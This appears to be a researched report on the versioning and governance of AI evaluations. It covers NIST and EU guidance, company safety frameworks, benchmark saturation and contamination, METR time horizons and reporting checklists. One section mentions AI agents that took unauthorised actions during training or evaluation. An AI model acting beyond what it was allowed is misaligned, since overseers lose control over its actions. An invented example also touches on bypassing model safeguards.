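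When the final version comes out, the company should check whether the passages it relied on have changed. If they haven't, it only needs to update the citation for its next test. If they have, it should use the final version for new tests and leave the old report's citation unchanged. Before comparing a new chatbot with the old one, it should also retest the old one under the new rules, or at least explain the difference. Readers can still use the network's own advice where the guidance states it in full, but where the guidance refers them to NIST for details, they need to check what NIST now recommends.

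The network published its guidance only about two months after its newest sources, which date from May 2026, although it had consulted many of the others by late March. The bibliography lists a Singapore government framework dated May 20 as accessed on March 27, so someone probably updated the entry without changing the access date. The network advises evaluators to number their tests with separate digits for major changes, additions and bug fixes, but its own guidance has no version number.

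The network's guidance does not cover tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools over many steps. It also leaves out uplift studies, attempts to break a model's safeguards and tests of how a model tends to behave. UK AISI expects the next guidance to focus on agents. Until then, evaluators have to combine several documents that their publishers update separately.

Combining guidance documents can reveal trade-offs that no single document covers. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using 70 to 80 percent of a benchmark's questions to tune prompts and reserving 20 to 30 percent for the final score, so that tuning doesn't inflate the result. An evaluator with 200 questions might use four for a first look, 150 for tuning and 46 for the score. By the statistics in AI 800-3, a score of 80 percent on 46 questions has a margin of error of about 12 points for generalised accuracy, twice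 the margin for all 200.

### Practices for AI incidents, issued within months

US agencies moved faster after AI agents took unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 such cases between July and October 2026, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. On October 16, no more than about 15 weeks after the first disclosure, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for handling these incidents.

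The White House asked for work on AI incident response in July 2025, and NIST held a workshop on it in May 2026. Members of a task group in NIST's consortium gave feedback on the practices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The three agencies published the text as "October 2026 Ver 1.0", while AI 800-2 was released as a draft for public comment.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) groups its practices into five stages, from preparation to reporting. The agencies expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details. They cite the edition of each main document they build on, such as "SP 800-61r3", the third revision of NIST's guide to cybersecurity incidents. When NIST revises that guide, readers will still know which edition the agencies used.

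NIST published the second revision of SP 800-61 in August 2012 and the third in April 2025, almost 13 years later. On November 2, 2026, it listed another update among its future work in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The revised guide may have one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The October practices work somewhat like an Air Force supplement, giving users something to follow during the main guide's longer revision, but the agencies haven't set a 40-day limit for merging the two.

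### Europe's duty to follow the state of the art

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". Like an undated reference to a whole field, this wording keeps the duty from going out of date, but nobody can look up exactly what the duty required on a given day.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, explains how companies can meet their duties under the Act. Drafting began in September 2024, and the Commission published the Code on July 10, 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2, 2026.

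Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to keep a written safety framework that is at least state of the art, and to update it when needed. The Code also requires rigorous evaluations. According to the network's guidance, these must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, which roughly means that the test is sound, its results apply outside the test, and others can repeat it.

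A company still has to decide which methods count as state of the art, and the network's guidance is an obvious source. A legal duty in Europe could therefore depend in practice on an American draft from January 2026. Dated guidance is useful even when the law doesn't cite it, because a regulator trying to show that a company's tests had fallen behind would need dated evidence of what other evaluators were doing at the time.

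The Code can go out of date too. The Act requires the Commission's AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of such codes as appropriate, particularly as standards emerge, but sets no interval. ISO standards, by contrast, must have their first review within five years.

### Late standards and new legal dates

The Act also has rules for *high-risk* AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write harmonised standards for these systems. Companies that follow the standards are presumed to comply with the rules. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 30, 2025. In October 2025 they agreed to speed up the most delayed drafts, partly by letting a standard go straight to publication after a successful enquiry vote.

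The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, so companies faced legal requirements without the standards that would explain how to meet them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the rules apply a set time after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, or on a final date if they never were. The Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan for.

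| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products, such as machinery | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The 16-month delay for stand-alone uses happened because the law depends on documents that don't exist yet, and it leaves people affected by these systems with less protection during that time. The US practice of citing only published editions avoids this problem but can leave rules citing old editions, such as the one that still cites the 1969 forklift standard.

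### Safety frameworks that companies revise alone

Most leading AI companies publish a framework that describes which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. A company can change its framework whenever its leaders agree. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 29 months.

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
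| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | More flexible rules for matching safeguards to abilities |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | New and clearer thresholds for dangerous abilities |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Fewer insider threats covered by the stricter security standard |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | No more unilateral commitment to pause |

A framework's publisher decides whether a change is major or minor. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was numbered as a minor change, but it narrowed the security standard eight days before Anthropic first applied that standard to a model. Readers who checked only for major versions would have missed the change.

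Before version 3.0, Anthropic committed to hold back or stop training a model if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. The new version separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds a public list of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

Anthropic argued that pausing on its own would do little good if less careful competitors carried on, and that no single company could provide some of the strongest safeguards. It also said the science of evaluation was too immature to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense given how fast AI was advancing and what competitors were doing. OpenAI had already written in its April 2025 framework that it might adjust its own requirements if a competitor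 released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, told *TIME* the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models. He also worried that, without clear thresholds, danger could build up gradually without any single moment causing alarm. Anthropic's point about competitors is serious, but a commitment to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, which is also when the company has most reason to revise it. A standards committee would have needed months and the agreement of other members to make the same change.

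### Rules for changing a framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Both SB 53 and the EU Code set rules for how companies change these frameworks.

| | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue | Companies that sign the safety chapter |
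| Regular review | At least once a year | At least every 12 months, or sooner if the company has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate |
| What a change requires | The new text and a justification, if the change is material | A version number, the date and a changelog explaining how and why the text changed |
| Who receives it | The public | The EU's AI Office, without redactions |
| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days |

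The EU Code's rules produce a better record of versions, while SB 53 gives the public an explanation of changes. SB 53 doesn't prevent a company from weakening its framework. A company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking a promise in its current framework, but it can avoid the fine by first removing the promise and publishing its reasons. The EU Code sets a minimum by requiring frameworks to stay at least state of the art. If most companies weakened their frameworks together, though, it would be harder to show that any one of them had fallen below that minimum.

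SB 53 also requires companies to describe how they take account of national and international standards, but it doesn't make clear whether a draft such as AI 800-2 counts as one. From January 2027, the law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", which currently depends on the amount of computation used in training. The legislature still has to pass any change.

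## Versions and retirement of AI benchmarks

A benchmark is technical guidance that a computer can run, consisting of questions, a scoring rule and often the software that puts the questions to the model. Some benchmarks may go out of date before NIST finishes AI 800-2, its draft advice on running them. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) lists five popular benchmarks that all gained successors within two years.

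### Saturation, contamination and faulty items

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. On a 100-question test, two models that score 97 and 98 differ by one question, which could be luck. One of them may still be far better at harder tasks the test leaves out.

*Contamination* happens when test questions or their answers get into the data that developers use to train models. It can be unintentional. Many benchmarks are public, and even companies with rules against training on them struggle to keep them out of enormous datasets, according to MLCommons, a non-profit industry consortium that runs benchmarks. Close paraphrases of test questions also get into training data, according to Kapoor and colleagues. Developers also train models on tasks that closely resemble benchmark tasks, so a model can do well on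 the test without gaining the broader ability.

*Faulty items* are questions with a wrong answer key or a scoring program that rejects correct answers. They matter little while models fail most of the sound questions, but when models score near the maximum, faulty items can account for most of the remaining errors.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified at OpenAI

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a set of 500 human-checked tasks, because some tasks in the original SWE-bench were impossible to solve (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Its scores became standard in announcements of new models. On February 23, 2026, 18 months after the launch, OpenAI stopped using it and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

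The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, according to the Chinese edition of the announcement, *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026). To find out why, OpenAI examined the tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6 percent of the benchmark. At least 59.4 percent of these tasks (about 82 of 138, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark) had tests that rejected working solutions.

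A model that fixed every bug but failed all the faulty tests would therefore score about 84 percent, only three points above the best score at the time. A much higher score could mean that the model had seen some of the solutions in training, since passing a faulty test may require matching a detail of the original programmer's fix. OpenAI's second reason for dropping the benchmark was that solutions had leaked into training data.

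ISO can withdraw a standard for everyone, but after OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, anyone could still run the benchmark and publish a score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*. It runs 484 of the 500 tasks, the ones it has validated on its own computers. In February 2026 it made large changes to its *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. Two scores labelled "SWE-bench Verified" can therefore come from different tasks and different software. A useful citation would give the task set, the scaffold and the run date.

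### How fast models are improving

How long a benchmark lasts depends on how fast models improve. The best-known measure of that improvement is the *time horizon* from METR, an evaluation organisation. METR hires professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Task length is measured in human time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much faster.

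In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next big update, came out on November 20. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that growth was still exponential for some abilities, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newsroom America puts the doubling time in the earlier version of the chart at four months. At that rate, the horizon would have grown almost sixfold in the ten months since NIST released the draft of AI 800-2.

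OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. On tasks that take four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent.

Progress is harder to measure on work that a program can't check. METR's November update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

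### From Time Horizon 1 to Time Horizon 1.1

METR numbers the versions of its task set. Time Horizon 1, from March 2025, had 170 tasks. On January 29, 2026, METR replaced it with Time Horizon 1.1, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. Many of the removed or revised tasks were confusing, had scoring errors or were easy to pass with a trick. METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute.

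METR ran some of the same models on both versions.

| Model | Time Horizon 1 (minutes) | Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

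METR's Time Horizon 1.1 lowered the estimated time horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones, so progress over the same period looked faster. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days under Time Horizon 1 and 131 days under Time Horizon 1.1. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the new version measures a slightly different quantity. It considered this acceptable in exchange for better tasks and narrower margins of error. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the margin of error fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

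To separate the effect of the new software from that of the new tasks, METR also compared five models on the old tasks under both Vivaria and Inspect. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, but the software's effect was small next to that of the new tasks.

Time Horizon 1.1 didn't last long. On May 8, 2026, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, it triples in 141, so the best models were due to reach 16 hours in mid-April. In February, METR (2026) had already described the new version as nearly saturated. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, as 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66.

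By the same arithmetic, doubling the ceiling to 32 hours would add only three or four months. Calibrating long tasks also takes a lot of work, because somebody has to spend days doing each one. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and estimated the rest.

Important changes to a benchmark don't always come with a new version number. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistical method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent (METR (2026)). The correction changed some models' horizons more than the move to version 1.1 had, but METR kept the same version number. It did date the correction in the change log on its results page, so a careful reader can tell whether a figure predates it.

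### Linking scores from two versions

A publisher can make scores from two versions of a benchmark comparable by running the same models on both. For example, it might replace version 1 with a harder version 2, run models A, B and C on both, and then test a new model, D, on version 2 only.

| Model | Version 1 (percent) | Version 2 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 42 |
| B | 70 | 50 |
| C | 80 | 58 |
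| D | not run | 66 |

Every 10 points on version 1 correspond to 8 points on version 2, and the scores fit a straight line:

version 2 score = 0.8 × version 1 score − 6

Model D's 66 is therefore equivalent to (66 + 6) / 0.8 = 90 on version 1. Someone who compared D's 66 with C's old 80 would think D was the weaker model, even though D beat C by eight points on the same test.

The conversion is reliable only within the range of scores from models that took both tests. A score of 82 on version 2 would convert to an impossible 110 percent on version 1, which has no questions hard enough to measure that much skill. An old model's score of 40 on version 1 would convert to 26 on version 2, but this is a guess because no model that weak took version 2.

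Real scores rarely fall on a line. The shifts in METR's table range from −57 to +55 percent, so no single multiplier converts old horizons into new ones. Contamination can also distort the conversion. If model C had seen some of the answers to version 1, its 80 would be too high, and the formula would overestimate other models' version 1 scores from their version 2 scores.

To link two versions of a benchmark, publishers can rerun old models on the new version, but only while those models are still available. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured under Time Horizon 1, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. Its chart uses the old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Publishers can also keep some questions from the old version in the new one and use them to align the two scales, as long as those questions haven't leaked.

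Linking reduces the conflict between keeping a test fresh and keeping its results comparable, but doesn't remove it. If METR had kept its 2025 tasks unchanged, the trend would have stayed consistent but become less and less informative about the latest models. Kapoor and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, *open-world evaluations*, in which researchers give an agent one long task in a real setting and study closely what it does. In their first test, an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, with one avoidable human intervention. Such tests can give early warning of a new ability, but a single run can't rank models. Repeating the test a year later isn't a fair comparison either, because more information about the task will be online by then.

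The trend in METR's chart is more reliable than any one estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, accounted for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. But the horizons themselves rose by 28 to 47 percent when the analysis counted people's failed attempts.

Some doublings of an AI's time horizon can be harder than others, even when the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

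### Scoring how long a benchmark will last

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) assesses 26 benchmarks for weaknesses that could mislead people who rely on the results. The paper's system, BenchRisk, lists 57 *failure modes*, or ways a benchmark can give faulty information, and 196 precautions against them. It scores each benchmark in five areas, including longevity.

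Every failure mode has a severity between 0 and 1, and a likelihood that starts at 1, the worst case. A precaution reduces one or both, and the benchmark earns points for the risk removed:

points = original severity × 1 − remaining severity × remaining likelihood

One longevity failure, with a severity of 0.8, is that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like and adjust a model until it does well. AILuminate, MLCommons' test of whether chatbots respond safely to hazardous requests, restricts such runs. This cuts the likelihood of the failure by 70%, so AILuminate gets 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a public test of common-sense reasoning, has no such restriction and gets no points. The effects of precautions multiply, so two that each halve the likelihood reduce it to a quarter.

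According to MLCommons, the median longevity score was 5 out of 100, and AILuminate scored 75. MLCommons runs AILuminate and has an interest in publicising this result, although it didn't produce the scores. The scores measure precautions, and McGregor and colleagues didn't follow the benchmarks to see which ones lasted. They relied on experts' judgement for the severities and the effects of precautions. They used only public documents, so a benchmark could lose points for a precaution that its publisher took but never described. When five of them separately scored a benchmark on social bias, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions. AILuminate's score is good evidence that MLCommons took the problem seriously, but it doesn't mean that AILuminate will last 15 times as long as the median benchmark.

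### Replacing prompts when the measurements decline

AILuminate's first version had 24,000 human-written prompts in 12 hazard categories. In April 2026 MLCommons published a plan to keep replacing the prompts. MLCommons will replace them when a measurement falls, without waiting for a scheduled review, much as new evidence triggers an update to a living clinical guideline. It keeps reserve prompts ready to rotate in.

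MLCommons will judge prompts partly with *item response theory*, which the makers of school and medical licensing exams use to assess their questions. In its common two-parameter form, the chance that a model with ability θ succeeds on an item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here *b* is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model succeeds half the time, and *a* is its *discrimination*, or how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. In AILuminate, success means a safe response. The table gives the chance of success for two invented models.

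| Prompt | Weaker model (θ = −1) | Stronger model (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Useful: a = 2, b = 0 | 12% | 88% |
| Poor discrimination: a = 0.2, b = 0 | 45% | 55% |
| Too easy: a = 2, b = −4 | over 99% | over 99% |

The first prompt clearly separates the two models. The other two prompts barely do, so MLCommons would consider replacing them. It will also watch for prompts whose results become correlated. If every model either passes both prompts or fails both, the second adds little information.

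Retiring prompts one at a time can distort the whole test. Suppose a hazard category has 2,000 prompts and MLCommons retires the 300 easiest. The category is now harder, so a model that hasn't changed will score lower. After each addition or retirement, the system will recalculate the balance across hazards, the spread of difficulty and the variety of language. If it finds a gap, it will produce a specification for the next batch of prompts.

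A safety benchmark also has a reason to keep some prompts that no longer separate models. If every current model safely refuses a request for help with a poison, the prompt doesn't help rank them, but it would still identify a future model that answered the request. MLCommons could keep such prompts in a separate set that doesn't affect the ranking.

MLCommons is building the first parts of the system during 2026 and has promised a paper with the full criteria. Until the criteria are public, outsiders can't tell how far a measurement has to fall before MLCommons replaces a prompt.

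### Secret tests and outside checks

Keeping prompts private slows contamination, but it also stops outsiders from finding mistakes. SWE-bench Verified was public, which helped its solutions leak but also let Epoch AI and others examine its tasks. Only MLCommons and its contributors can examine AILuminate's hidden prompts. McGregor and colleagues accept that researchers may learn more from a public benchmark, and recommend their precautions only for benchmarks used for real-world decisions.

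MLCommons publishes its methods but keeps the prompts private. It plans to record who wrote each prompt, when, how and why, so that an auditor could check its decisions. It also wants volunteers and members of the public to write prompts, after a qualification process. This should make the prompts more varied, but more people will have seen them, and some volunteers may work for companies whose models AILuminate tests.

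Even private prompts have to be sent to the model being tested. MLCommons sends its prompts through channels agreed with the companies whose models it tests, because thousands of hazardous requests would otherwise set off their abuse filters. A company could in principle recognise and store the prompts. When METR tests open-source models on its private tasks, it limits this risk by using only hosting services that don't keep the data.

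METR keeps many of its tasks private but publishes its analysis code and its results for each model, so Fithian and ErnestScribbler could re-estimate the horizons. But ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time, and asked METR for the data. Benchmark publishers could also release prompts after retiring them. This would let outsiders look for faulty items, but only after the scores that depended on those items had been in use for some time.

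## Proposed standards for frontier AI evaluation

A benchmark score means little unless readers know which model produced it, when, and with what settings. Most papers that test language models leave out at least one of these. Since 2025, researchers and independent evaluators have proposed several standards that would require testers to report such details. These standards were written outside ISO and the other formal standards bodies, so testers have to follow them only if a journal, contract or law requires it.

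### How far papers lag behind the best models

An audit first published in May 2026 covers 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, education, coding and other fields. The auditors used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate how far the strongest model in each paper trailed the best one available at the time of the test. Epoch AI calculates the index from many benchmark scores using item response theory, and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The auditors treat 12 points as one generation of models, based on the average difference between four pairs such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

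*Temporal lag* arises when researchers test a model that newer ones have overtaken. *Tier lag* arises when they test a company's cheaper model instead of a stronger one it released at about the same time. Suppose a hospital tests a model that scores 130 on the index. The same company's strongest model from that time scores 138, and the best model on the market scores 150. The tier lag is 8 points, the temporal lag is 12 and the total gap is 20.

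The hospital may also have switched off the model's *reasoning mode*, which lets it work through a problem before answering. The index wouldn't show this, because it uses each model's best score under any settings. The auditors therefore counted unreported settings separately.

| Measure | Result | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap to the best model | 10.45 points | 12,668 |
| Growth in the gap | 4.07 points a year | 12,242 |
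| Median gap where the paper states its test date | 3.52 points | 746 |
| Median tier lag where a stronger sibling existed | 12.63 points | 4,014 |
| Full text states the test date | 18.4 percent | 4,757 |
| Full text states whether reasoning mode was on | 21.2 percent | 524 |
| Full text states every setting that applies | 1.2 percent | 3,052 |

The best models gained about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median gap equals about ten months of progress. But the gap depends heavily on how long before publication the auditors assumed a test took place when a paper didn't state its date. They assumed 180 days. With no delay the median gap would be 14.84 points, and with a delay of a year it would be 3.83.

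Among the 746 papers with stated dates, the gap amounted to only three to four months. Researchers may generally run their tests earlier than the auditors assumed, which would make the main figure too high. Or researchers who record their dates may take more care to use recent models. The auditors can't tell how much each explanation contributes, because so few papers give a date.

The tier lag is also sensitive to a single release date. The auditors counted only sibling models released within 90 days of each other. In 2,588 of the 4,014 papers, the pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose listed dates are exactly 90 days apart. Using OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4 makes the gap 91 days, which excludes the pair and lowers the median tier lag to 8.54 points.

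Many papers don't identify their model properly. In 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, the auditors recorded the strongest model as GPT-3.5 or something older, but only 174 of these papers named such a model. Most of the others used only the undated name "ChatGPT", a product that OpenAI has run on many models. The auditors treated this as GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they took each paper's date into account instead, the median gap across the audit fell to 9.01 points.

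A large gap doesn't make a paper wrong. The auditors didn't rerun any tests, so they can't say whether a newer model would have reversed a conclusion. A paper reporting that GPT-4 misreads heart traces may be right about GPT-4, and the next model may misread them too. The problem is when the abstract attributes the error to "AI" in general. The auditors estimate that 52.5 percent of abstracts generalize this way. They used a language model to classify the abstracts and corrected its errors against 231 papers that two people had coded. Using only one coder's labels would give 50.2 or 58.6 percent, depending on the coder.

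The auditors have also revised their figures. An earlier version of the audit put the median gap at 10.85 points and its growth at 5.53 points a year. Anyone who cites the audit without naming the version could overstate the growth by more than a third.

### VERSIO-AI, a checklist for papers

The auditors wrote a checklist, VERSIO-AI, for anyone who publishes a claim about what a model can do. The 13 items in version 1.2 cover the model's exact identifier, its rank within its model family, its settings, how and when it was used, what it was compared with, the number of runs, and whether the conclusion fits the evidence.

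Three of the items form a core that most authors could satisfy in about two sentences:

- Item 1 is the exact model identifier.
- Item 5 is the kind of ability the paper claims to measure, which has to match the model. A paper that tested GPT-5.4 mini would fail this item if it presented its results as the limit of what AI can do.
- Item 7 is whether reasoning mode was on, if the model has one.

The full specification has a DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to a document even if its web address changes. Zenodo, the archive that hosts the specification, issues a DOI for each version and another that always leads to the latest version, so authors can make either a dated or an undated reference.

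The audit paper and the specification are both called v1.2, but they give different grounds for rejecting a paper. In the audit paper, the auditors propose that editors reject a paper without review if it fails items 1, 5 or 7. In the specification and its template for journals, the grounds are items 1 and 3, the model version and the date of the test. A paper that meets the core items but gives no date would therefore pass under the audit paper and fail under the specification. The auditors acknowledge that they haven't reconciled the two. A journal that wants to adopt VERSIO-AI would have to state in its own instructions which rule it uses.

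The comment period is also unclear. The auditors say in one place that comments will open within 60 days, and in another that a 60-day period begins when the paper is posted. They expect most changes to be in item 5 and in item 12, on sampling settings and repeated runs. They have published a procedure for revising items and want to repeat the audit in the second quarter of 2028.

The VERSIO-AI paper favors absorbing its items into existing guidelines for reporting medical AI research, such as CONSORT-AI for clinical trials and TRIPOD-LLM for prediction models. Researchers already have to work with those guidelines, so this would probably improve adoption. But the items would then change only when the bodies behind the guidelines revised them, which could be too slow for a list of model settings.

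### STREAM, a checklist for model reports

When AI companies release a new model, they usually publish a *model report*, also called a system card, which includes the results of tests for dangerous abilities. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for how these reports should describe one kind of test, benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons risks.

STREAM version 1 has 28 criteria in six groups. Normally no more than 23 apply to one test, because some are alternatives that depend on details such as whether people or a model graded the answers. Each criterion has a minimum requirement, which earns half a point, and a fuller one, which earns a full point. The minimum for the criterion on the number of questions is to state how many the model answered. If these came from a longer test, full credit also requires the length of the original and an explanation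 of how the company chose the subset.

Only evidence in the report itself counts, so a company has to repeat experts' scores on a benchmark even if the benchmark's own paper already gives them. This makes reports longer, but readers don't have to gather the evidence from several documents the way a TLS programmer does.

A company loses no points for leaving out details that could help someone build a weapon if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and the report includes a statement from that body. According to UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute similarly favours maximum transparency about a test's purpose and methods but would withhold hazardous datasets and details of how to bypass a model's safeguards.

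McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies before publishing STREAM. They call it an evolving standard, expect to update it as the science matures, and invite others to improve it. This leaves open who would decide between competing improvements. If a university and a regulator each published a revised STREAM, readers would need an explicit statement of which one replaced version 1.

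Even version 1 is easy to cite wrongly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) refers to the criterion on example questions as 1.ii in one place and 1.iii in another. In the published checklist it is 1.iii, while 1.ii covers which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability. The slip is small, but an auditor who looked up 1.ii would check the wrong criterion.

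### One test report under both checklists

In an invented example, a company releases a model called Heron in March 2027. Its report says: "On our private test of laboratory troubleshooting, Heron scored 62 percent, below the expert average of 65. AI cannot yet match specialists." The table lists the details the company left out and the checklist that would have required each one.

| What the company left out | VERSIO-AI | STREAM |
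|---|---|---|
| It tested a smaller model, heron-small-0114 | Yes | Yes |
| It ran the test from January 18 to 20 | Yes | No |
| It was about to sell a stronger sibling, the full-size Heron | Yes | No |
| Reasoning mode was off | Yes | Yes, with other details of elicitation |
| Safeguards were on, and the model refused 6 questions, which counted as wrong | No | Yes |
| It used 50 questions, picked at random from 200 | No | Yes |
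| It ran the test once | Yes | Yes |
| The "experts" were five postdoctoral researchers | Partly | Yes |
| Only a score below 40 percent would have ruled out the ability | No | Yes |

With these details, readers can check the company's conclusion. The model got 31 of 50 questions right, with a margin of error of about 13 points by the statistics in NIST AI 800-3. Its score across all such questions could plausibly be between 49 and 75 percent, so the test doesn't show that the model is worse than the experts. The refusals matter even more, because the model answered only 44 questions and got 70 percent of them right, which is above the experts' average. Somebody who bypassed the safeguards might get help at that level, and perhaps better help from the full-size Heron.

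Under VERSIO-AI, the company would also have to replace "AI cannot yet match specialists" with a claim about heron-small-0114 and its settings. Neither VERSIO-AI nor STREAM has a separate item for the test's version. If the company rewrote 20 of its private questions in June and tested another model, it could report both scores under the same test name. This omission could be as misleading as leaving out the model's identifier, since GPT-5's measured time horizon rose by 55 percent when METR updated its task set. STREAM comes closer to covering the test's version, because Reed and colleagues interpret it as requiring companies to note any departure from a benchmark's usual method.

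### AEF-1, Evaluation Cards and an EU task force

VERSIO-AI and STREAM cover what testers write down, while AEF-1 covers the conditions under which outsiders test, such as their independence and access to the model. AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent testing organisations. Transluce promised "a new standard for independent evaluations" in *AI Evaluator Forum*, its invitation to the network's public launch in San Diego.

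The name AEF-1 doesn't show how revisions will be labelled. The forum could keep the name and change the date, as the Pentagon does with Instruction 5025.01, or call the new text AEF-2, which readers might mistake for a standard on another subject. A company that promises to work under AEF-1 should give the date of the version it means.

*Evaluation Cards* proposes a common format for evaluation results, which now appear in incompatible forms across leaderboards, company blogs and papers. Its monitoring tool applies the format to 101,843 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. These results cover less than 3 percent of the roughly 3.7 million possible pairs of model and benchmark. Many of those pairs would make no sense, but with coverage this low, readers can rarely compare two models on the same test.

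The paper that introduced Evaluation Cards was in its second version by June 9, 2026. Seven months earlier, *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) had proposed an unrelated format for concise evaluation summaries, with almost the same name. A journal that told authors to "include an evaluation card" would get two kinds of document. Other researchers have proposed Audit Cards, which record the context of an evaluation, including its budget and any independent review.

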